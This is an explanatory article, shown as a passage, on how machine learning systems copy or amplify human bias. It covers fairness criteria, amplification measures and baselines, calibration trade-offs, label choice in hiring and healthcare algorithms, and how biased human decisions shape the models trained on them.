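# Preventing bias in machine learning: which safeguards reduce the amplification of human bias, and when they work

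## What bias amplification is and where it enters a learned system

Machine learning systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or medical advice. They learn from records of what people decided, wrote or photographed, and those records carry human bias, meaning systematic differences in how people treat groups. A system can pass that bias on at about its original strength, or it can strengthen it. Researchers call it bias amplification when a system's output links group to outcome more strongly than the data or people it learned from did. The concern is with protected groups, which are people who share a trait, such as sex, race or nationality, that a system should not use to disadvantage them unfairly.

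### From examples to decisions

A supervised model, the usual kind for decisions about people, learns from examples that each pair facts about a case with a recorded answer, called the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the labels, in the hope that the same patterns hold for new cases. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a hiring committee that knows each applicant's college grades and interview score. The label is each past hire's average performance review after two years. The model predicts that review for each new applicant, and the committee hires everyone above a cutoff.

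Commercial screening works in much the same way. Employers using the American vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model using the gameplay of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 led to a recommendation. The score measures resemblance to people who already hold the job rather than ability to do it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million such applications. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of them, and employers were unlikely to look further at the rest.

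### Four ways to compare groups

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and suppose someone knows for certain who is qualified (in practice nobody does). The base rate, the share who are truly qualified, is 60% for the men and 40% for the women. A screening system then produces these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 45 | 30 |
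| Unqualified but selected (false positives) | 10 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 55% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 45/55 = 82% | 30/45 = 67% |

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group. If Ŷ = 1 means "selected" and A is the group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A) must not depend on A. This system fails because it selects 55% of one group and 45% of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that an employer can satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups.

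They proposed two alternatives that use the true outcome, Y. Equal opportunity requires the same selection rate for qualified people in every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) must not depend on A. Equalized odds also requires this for unqualified people, so that both true and false positive rates match across groups. The system in the table meets both criteria.

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. If "selected" counts as the score, a selected man has an 82% chance of being qualified and a selected woman has a 67% chance, so the system fails this criterion. Changing the system to fix one failure will affect its results on other criteria, because no system can meet all four when base rates differ.

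US employment practice uses a looser version of demographic parity. Adverse impact occurs when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The ratio for women in the table is 45/55, or 0.82, just above the threshold. The result can depend on whether applications are pooled or each position is examined separately. Across all applications handled by pymetrics, a vendor that tried to debias every model, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions.

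### Copying, amplifying and reducing

To tell whether a system has amplified bias, we have to compare its gap between groups with a baseline. Suppose recruiters used to advance 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of ten points. A model that learned from their decisions copies the bias if its own gap is also about ten points, amplifies it if the gap is twenty, and reduces it if the gap is five.

Barocas and colleagues expect learning algorithms to copy human bias by default. An algorithm has no general way to tell a useful pattern (smoking is associated with cancer) from a stereotype (girls like pink), so it learns both.

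Technical papers usually measure bias amplification against the training data. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, say a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training statistics would predict. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that a model with no errors has no amplification under this definition, even if it selects groups at very unequal rates. For example, a model that exactly reproduced the decisions of prejudiced recruiters would have zero amplification.

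Measured amplification also depends on which training examples serve as the baseline. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with the captioned images used to train it. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to training images whose captions, like the prompts, did not mention gender, because women made up 10% of the engineers in those images too. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, against 30% for male mechanics. Across 62 occupations, using training images whose captions resembled the prompts reduced average measured amplification from 12.57 to 4.35 percentage points, so the mismatch between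 captions and prompts explained most, but not all, of the apparent effect.

An employer will often care more about a different baseline, the human process that the system replaces. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used interview records from a Fortune 500 firm to work out whom two algorithms would have invited. Under the firm's recruiters, 9.4% of interviewees were Black or Hispanic. A standard supervised model would have cut that to 4.2%. An algorithm that favours applicants whose estimates are most uncertain, in order to learn more, would have raised it to 24.3%. Both algorithms would have invited a larger share of women than the recruiters did. The standard model would therefore have widened one disparity while helping another disadvantaged group, which a single verdict on the whole system would have hidden.

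The remaining baseline is the real world. According to *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), prompts for male-dominated jobs produced images of men 93.0% of the time, which is higher than the share of men in labour statistics. We can't tell from this comparison whether the models exaggerated the share of men in their training data or the web had already exaggerated the share in the workforce.

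Broad claims about amplification need a stated baseline. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that language models exaggerate bias relative to both their training data and the humans who produced it. They also report that nearly all the research they draw on came from outsiders without access to the training data, so the comparison with humans is better supported than the comparison with the data.

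### Doctors and nurses

A model trained to fit its data can still amplify a bias in that data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example, using photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will output "nurse" for every photograph, raising the share of nurses from 67% of the labels to 100% of the outputs. A model that samples its answers, giving "nurse" to a random two thirds of the photographs, keeps the share at 67%.

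The amplifying model is also more accurate, at 67% compared with about 56% for the sampling model, whose random label matches the true one with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Anyone who picks models by accuracy alone will therefore pick the one that never identifies the doctors, even if no one involved is prejudiced.

The same arithmetic applies to job applicants. Suppose recruiters advanced 60% of men and 40% of women, and the CVs held no useful information apart from sex. A model that always chose the most likely decision would advance every man and reject every woman, widening the gap from 20 points to 100. Real CVs hold more information, so the real effect is smaller, but it can appear wherever the other evidence is weak enough for group membership to decide the outcome. Sampling decisions from the predicted probabilities would prevent this amplification, but it would leave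 decisions partly to chance, which is more acceptable for tagging photos than for hiring.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "consistently calibrated" if its models show about as much bias as their training data. This term is unrelated to the calibration of scores in the table above.

### Where bias gets in

Bias can first enter a learned system through the choice of label. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help because his labels are human ratings, so the new examples contain the raters' bias too.

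This case also shows the limit of a well-known argument for algorithms. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that an algorithm has no hidden agenda. It treats an applicant's race or sex as just another variable, and gives that variable no weight if it doesn't predict the outcome. This is an advantage over a prejudiced person when the outcome is something like whether someone turned up in court. But sex may predict a manager's opinion very well, and an algorithm trained to predict that opinion will then use it.

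Bias can also enter through who is in the data. A firm that has hired few women has few examples of women who succeeded, so a model trained on data about its current staff has few such examples to learn from. Careful sampling does not fully solve this. Suresh and Guttag note that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a representative sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for its members.

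Training can then add bias that neither the labels nor the sample contained. In controlled experiments, Hall and colleagues found that amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise group membership more easily than the outcome it is meant to predict. Hiring looks like a bad case, since a first name often reveals an applicant's sex but little on a résumé predicts future performance. Deleting the name and the "sex" column still leaves proxies, which are variables that stand in for another. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites Amazon's résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Some proxies are awkward to drop because they are also relevant to the job. Barocas and colleagues give the example of the age at which someone started programming, which correlates with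 gender but also bears on skill.

After training, a careless cutoff for turning scores into decisions can amplify bias on its own. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined an image model that labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. They changed only the cutoff, so that the predicted share matched the real one, and measured amplification dropped from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy designed for this purpose in the original study had reached 0.021.

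People may or may not follow a system's advice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was blatant. Working recruiters in Denmark behaved differently in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex, where recruiters could consult an algorithm's list of candidates before running their own search. Recruiters who skipped the list contacted women at 0.813 times the rate of men. The ratio was 0.699 for the top of the algorithm's list alone and 0.854 for recruiters who looked at the list and then ran their own search. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the jobs in the two conditions may have differed, and they worked from search results without names or photographs. Still, the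 list was more skewed toward men than the recruiters' own choices, and recruiters who saw it did not become as skewed as the list.

A learned system can amplify bias when it is retrained on data it helped to produce. Applicants whom a screening model recommends can become employees, who serve as positive examples for the next model, while those it rejects leave no record of how they would have performed. Taori and Hashimoto describe the same loop for photographs, where users let a model tag their pictures and post them online, and the next version trains on those tags, including the mistakes. They also prove that amplification stays bounded if each round of training adds little bias and people keep supplying fresh labels.

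## Choosing a measure of bias and a baseline

Every safeguard changes some gap between groups, so a builder has to choose which gap to measure before judging whether the safeguard helped. That choice also determines what data the project has to collect. Measuring demographic parity requires only the decisions and each person's group. Measuring equal opportunity also requires the true outcomes, which an employer rarely learns for rejected applicants. Measuring amplification requires a baseline, and the result leaves out any bias already in that baseline.

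The choice of measure can change which system appears most biased. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) re-examined published results for five face recognition algorithms. The weakest recognised 65.0% of Asian women and 79.8% of Asian men, and the strongest recognised 90.0% and 96.8%. The weakest algorithm is the most biased of the five, and the strongest the least, if bias is measured as the difference in percentage points. But the weakest is the least biased if bias is measured as the ratio of error rates, because its error rate for women is 1.7 times its rate for men, compared with 3.1 times for the strongest. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose measuring bias by the number of test cases needed to detect the gap statistically, with a smaller number meaning more bias. That number is 154 for the weakest algorithm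 and 214 for the strongest, so in this case the weakest is the more biased of the two, as it is when measured by the difference in percentage points. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes its system look good.

### Measuring amplification

The best-known amplification measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of images that show a given gender:

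b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that pair activity o with group g, and the sum runs over all groups. Women appeared in 66% of the cooking images in the training data and in 84% of the images that the trained model labelled as cooking, so the model amplified this link by 0.18. The overall measure averages such changes:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

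Here b\* is calculated from the training data, b̃ is calculated from the model's output on new images, and |O| is the number of activities. The sum covers only group-activity pairs in which the group has more than an equal share of the activity (more than half when there are two groups). Mean amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects in a second dataset. For activities that were already at least 70% male or female, it was 0.072.

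Wang and Russakovsky found that this measure can have the wrong sign when one group is much larger. The object dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure counts ovens as a male object, although 56% is well below men's share of the whole dataset. The trained model predicted men with ovens even less often. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure showed a reduction in bias of 0.10.

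The measure also can't show whether gender is affecting the model's object predictions or objects are affecting its gender predictions. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. The model might have been predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or labelling people as men because a keyboard was present. Wang and Russakovsky checked both. The model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%, but it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men. The error was in recognising gender, so improving object recognition would not have fixed it.

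Their directional measure separates the two influences:

BiasAmp→ = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

The sum runs over every pair of a group a and a task t, where |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks. The term y is 1 if the group and task occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. For the influence of group on task, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts the task for that group minus the task's true rate in the group, P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a). For the influence of task on group, Δ is P(Â = a | T = 1) − P(A = a | T = 1). Because of the minus sign in the formula, lowering a rate that was already low also counts as amplification.

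One of their examples can be restated as a hiring case. Suppose 90 men and 30 women apply, and recruiters advance 30 of the men (33%) and 20 of the women (67%). A model then advances every woman and no men. By the older measure, the initial bias favours men, because they made up 30 of the 50 people advanced. Their share falls from 0.6 to 0, which gives a score of −0.6, apparently a large improvement. The directional measure counts both the 1/3 fall in the men's already lower rate and the 1/3 rise in the women's already higher rate as positive. The average is +1/3, which correctly shows amplification.

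A model that never predicts an applicant's sex can amplify bias only from group to task. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that captioning systems could avoid amplifying bias from task to group by writing "person" instead of "man" or "woman".

### What newer measures add

Both of these measures report zero when the labels are balanced, even if the pictures are not. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a dataset in which half the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. If nobody labelled the hairnets, a model can still learn to connect them with both women and cooking. Their measure, directional predictability amplification, replaces counting with guessing. One small model guesses the recorded task from a person's group, and another guesses the main model's prediction from the same information. If D is the success of the guesses about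 the data and M is the success of the guesses about the model, then:

DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

On a balanced set of activity photographs, the older directional measure gave zero for all nine models tested. DPA ranked the models in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender influenced their predictions.

DPA is a poor choice for hiring, as Tokas and colleagues themselves point out. If 200 men and 100 women apply and the firm hires 50 men and 25 women, both groups have a 25% chance of being hired, and the older directional measure shows no bias in the data. DPA shows bias because it counts data as unbiased only when every combination of group and outcome has equal numbers. Someone who guessed "rejected" for every applicant would be right 75% of the time without knowing anyone's sex. DPA also gives only a net figure, so amplification against one group can cancel out a reduction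 elsewhere.

Captions need a different approach because two captions can mention the same objects but mean different things. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, hide the gendered words in each caption and test how well a classifier can guess the person's gender from the rest. To test the opposite direction, they hide the objects instead. In all 13 captioning models they examined, gender influenced objects less than it did in the human captions, but in eight of them, objects influenced gender more. (Three of the 13 had not been trained on those human captions, so their scores are differences from people rather than amplification.) Measuring each direction separately also revealed a trade-off in one debiasing method, Equalizer, that a single combined score would have hidden. Equalizer slightly reduced the influence of objects on gender, from 27.4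 to 25.5 on a scale that runs to 100, but it increased the influence of gender on objects from −43.7 to −8.9, which removed most of the model's advantage over people.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of the automated scoring of pupils' written test answers, breaks amplification down into types of error. A group's predicted rate of high scores exceeds its true rate by its false positives minus its false negatives. Amplification against English learners therefore appears when the model wrongly gives high scores to other pupils and wrongly withholds them from English learners, and builders can check for these errors. Errors within a group can also cancel out. If a system rejects ten qualified women and selects ten unqualified women instead, the women's selection rate and the system's amplification score stay the same.

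Simple measures can still be useful. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) measures bias in image generators only by the share of images that match a stereotype, such as male surgeons and female nurses, on the grounds that the alternatives are harder to compute or interpret.

### The baseline can decide the result

Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, choose pronouns for people in various occupations, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. The model amplified bias by 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", and by 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, part of its training text. The score was −0.125 relative to US labour statistics, a reduction in bias. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* partly addresses this dependence on the baseline by scoring each image generator twice, once with American and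 once with global labour data.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), a study of 29 language models and 177 occupations, shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. It found that the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These patterns were weak in models that had gone through only the initial training on text, so the later training that shapes a model's behaviour had amplified them. But the racial pattern was the reverse of the one found in decades of experiments on human employers. The earlier model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of a training stage, but deciding whether to replace recruiters requires comparing the model with them.

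Dropping the baseline doesn't help. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) notes that without an objective benchmark, it is difficult to tell whether a test of human bias has found an accurate perception of inequality or an exaggerated one.

When the baseline is biased, a low amplification score is almost no evidence of fairness. COMPAS is an American tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in its predictions at nearly every cutoff, yet Black and white defendants had very different false positive rates at all realistic cutoffs. Data on reoffending usually come from arrest records, which can reflect past bias in policing, and a model with zero amplification can still reproduce all of that bias.

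### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating from COMPAS. Northpointe, which developed the tool, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when a rating has the same meaning for two groups that reoffend at different rates, their error rates must be unequal. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

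Round numbers make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a tool flags defendants as high risk, and precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 120 | 240 |
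| Flagged but do not reoffend | 80 | 160 |
| Precision | 120/200 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% |
| True positive rate | 120/200 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 160/600 = 26.7% |

Group 2 has twice as many false positives and fewer people who could be one. Chouldechova's equation gives the general rule, with p as the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

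If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates p, the difference in p/(1 − p) makes their false positive rates differ.

Suppose the builder requires a false positive rate of 10% in group 2 as well. The tool can then wrongly flag only 60 people in that group. If it still catches 240 reoffenders, precision in group 2 rises to 80%, so flagged people in group 2 are more likely to reoffend than flagged people in group 1. If precision instead stays at 60%, the tool can catch only 90 of the 400 reoffenders, a true positive rate of 22.5%.

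Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They required scores to be calibrated in each group and to have the same average in both groups for reoffenders, and likewise for non-reoffenders. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

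The only exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make all three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. With equal base rates, giving everybody the same score would meet all three, but the scores would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges too.

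Better prediction can still reduce the conflict. If precision and the true positive rate were both 90% in the example above, the false positive rates would be 2.5% and 6.7%, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of almost 17.

### Matching the criterion to the use

Equal false positive rates matter most when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. The difference between the groups' average sentences is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in flagging rates. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, people in group 2 who would not have reoffended serve two months more on average than their counterparts in group 1. When a flag brings help, such as extra support after release, the people the tool misses lose out, so the true positive rate deserves more attention.

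The case for calibration is strongest when a person reads the score and makes the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if flagged people have a 60% risk in one group and an 80% risk in the other, that person has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

According to Chouldechova, demographic parity suits employment and university admissions, because law or policy may call for selecting the same proportion of each group, but it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. An employer can also check demographic parity without knowing who was truly qualified. Equal opportunity suits an employer that wants to avoid overlooking qualified people, but only if it has a trustworthy record of who was qualified.

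Amplification measures work best where correct labels exist and the system ought to match them. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of detecting automated accounts on social media, where a detector might too readily flag accounts with names from certain regions.

### How far to trust a measured gap

A fixed limit on the acceptable gap applies equally to a group of 10 people and a group of 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a gap must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the paper's test finds a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of applicants, as many employers do, a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 people for the test to find one. Groups defined by two or more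 traits, such as older Black women, can easily be smaller than that. A non-significant result for such a group is very weak evidence that the system treats it fairly.

Small groups also make the rates erratic. With three qualified people in a group, the true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and with none it is undefined. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) compare a small group's result with the spread of results expected for a group that size if the system performed the same on it as on a reference group. They also offer a way to make the rates more stable by using information from other groups, though this could pull a real disparity toward the average and hide it.

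Another way to show the uncertainty is to resample the test set many times and recalculate the measure each time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, did this 5,000 times for each result, including those for a group of 42 people. Its intervals account for which people happened to be in the test set, but not for how the results might change after retraining the model.

Retraining the same model can change its measured bias a great deal, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that overall performance barely changed from run to run, while the gap in error rates between groups varied widely. The gap also kept changing within a single run after performance had settled. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy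 Machine Learning* (2023), the random starting point affected group fairness more than the other training choices did, and the variation was worse for groups defined by more than one trait. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image models five times each and could rank them reliably by accuracy, but not by amplification or by the gap in false positive rates. In their survey of fairness papers, 25 of 48 reported a fairness result without error bars.

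Noise also makes bias hard to measure in language models. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) changed demographic details in cases put to 11 models and found that 2.2% of decisions changed, below the study's 5% noise level. The paper presents this as a sign that protections against demographic bias broadly work. That may be right, but a consistent 2% tilt against one group would affect many people over thousands of applications, and this test could not distinguish it from noise.

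A builder comparing two safeguards should train each version several times and report the range of results, along with the uncertainty from the test set. Picking the run with the smallest gap is risky because its advantage may not hold for new people.

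## Choosing what the system should predict

A model with no measured amplification can still be predicting the wrong thing. Builders rarely have data on what they want to know, such as how ill a patient will become or how well an applicant would do the job, so they use a recorded proxy, such as medical spending or past hiring decisions. If the proxy understates one group's need or ability, a model that predicts the proxy more accurately will reproduce that error more closely.

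### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

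The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients with the same score. These readings are a useful check because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor.

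The algorithm did not use race. Its label was medical spending in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking calibration against that label alone would not have revealed a problem. In the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 less per year for Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

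To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so a new label would probably have a smaller effect.

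They then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
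| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected under the new model accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which these programmes mainly reduce.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been Black if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

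The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's label, to an index of health and cost, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on better health labels for a future version, so the 84% comes from existing records and doesn't measure what happened to patients after a new version went into use.

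### Testing a candidate label

A builder can run much the same test on other labels if a second measure is available that is closer to the real goal. For a hiring model trained on managers' ratings, that might be sales figures or scores on a blind-marked work sample. If women consistently sell more than men with the same rating, the ratings are biased against women.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) recommends collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people if collecting it for everyone costs too much. Even if the subset is too small to train a model, developers can use it to check which of several models predicts the true outcome best.

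The builder should also train otherwise identical models on each plausible label and compare whom they select. In the health study, all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown how much the choice of label mattered. When the selected groups differ this much, choosing the label means deciding who gets help, so the people responsible for the programme should choose it. If no better label exists, statistical methods can sometimes correct the existing one.

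### Copying decisions or learning from outcomes

Biased human decisions can produce a biased model, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the result depends on whether the bias changes the label or only changes who enters the data.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job with identical CVs. In each group, managers can tell from an interview that 20 applicants are strong (90% would succeed in the job), 30 are average (60% would) and 50 are weak (20% would). The data don't include these impressions. Overall, 46% of each group would succeed. The managers hire men with at least a 50% chance of success, but require at least an 80% chance for women. They hire 50 men, of whom 36 succeed, and 20 women, of whom 18 succeed.

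A model that knows each applicant's CV and sex could learn from this history in three ways:

| Label | Training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the job | People hired | 36/50 = 72% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Was hired and succeeded | All applicants | 36/100 = 36% | 18/100 = 18% |

The model trained to predict hiring copies the managers' bias. So does the model that counts everyone who wasn't hired as a failure. But the model trained on the performance of people hired leans toward women, because the women had to clear a higher bar. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Their proof rests on the following equation:

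E[Y | x, g, hired] = μ(x, g) + E[U | U ≥ T]

Here Y is job performance, x is the recorded information and g is the group. μ(x, g) is the average performance of all applicants with that record in that group. U is how much the unrecorded information raises or lowers a person's expected performance, and T is the level U must reach for the managers to hire that person. Bias against women raises T for women and so raises the average U of the women hired. In the example, μ is 46% for both groups, and the second term adds 26 percentage points for men and 44 for women.

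The result depends on several assumptions. The managers must know something useful that is not in the data. If they saw only the CV, the second term would be zero and the model's predictions would be correct for both groups. The managers must also discriminate by setting a higher bar for women rather than, for example, by judging women less accurately. Finally, the recorded outcome must be unbiased. If reviewers recognised only 14 of the 18 successful women, the women's recorded success rate would fall to 70%, just below the men's, and the reversal would disappear.

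A model that reverses the managers' bias can still be unfair. The first model overestimates everybody and prefers women to equally able men. Under the theorem, more bias in the managers leads to higher predictions for the group they disfavour, but the model won't necessarily favour that group overall. Measuring the distortion requires outcomes for applicants the managers would have rejected.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As bias against Black people increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer of them in the half it rated riskier, while a model trained to predict whether officers would search someone placed more of them there. Because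 the researchers added the bias themselves, the test supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

Many hiring tools are closer to the table's second row than to its first. The pymetrics models described earlier, for example, largely learned whom employers had hired and kept.

### When inconsistent decisions help

Copying human decisions can still produce a system less biased than the humans. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that this happens when the humans are inconsistent enough. His model uses the label in the table's third row, which counts a candidate as a success if a recruiter chose them for interview and they then passed it.

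Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate to interview. Type 1 passes the interview 60% of the time and type 0 passes 30% of the time, but the recruiter is biased toward type 0. Because of mood, workload and other chance factors, the recruiter still chooses type 1 in 40% of cases. In the records, a type 1 candidate is therefore chosen and passes in 0.4 × 60% = 24% of cases, and a type 0 candidate in 0.6 × 30% = 18%. A model that always picks the type with the higher rate will pick type 1 every time, which removes the bias from the decisions.

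If the recruiter chooses type 1 in only 25% of cases, the rates become 15% and 22.5%. The model then picks type 0 every time, and type 1 loses the quarter of the places it used to get. This is bias amplification, because the model always follows a preference that the recruiter followed only 75% of the time. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the two pass rates, the model picks type 1 only if the recruiter chooses type 1 in more than p₀/(p₀ + p₁) of cases, which is one third here. The bigger the true difference in quality, the less often the recruiter has to choose type 1 for the model to pick it.

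Recruiters' inconsistency is much less useful when interviewers' grading is biased too. If interviewers failed half of the type 1 candidates who deserved to pass, the recorded pass rates for the two types would be equal. The model would then prefer type 1 only if recruiters already chose it more than half the time.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications and approved about 800. Half of these, chosen at random, got an automatic interview, and the rest went to human screeners as usual. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

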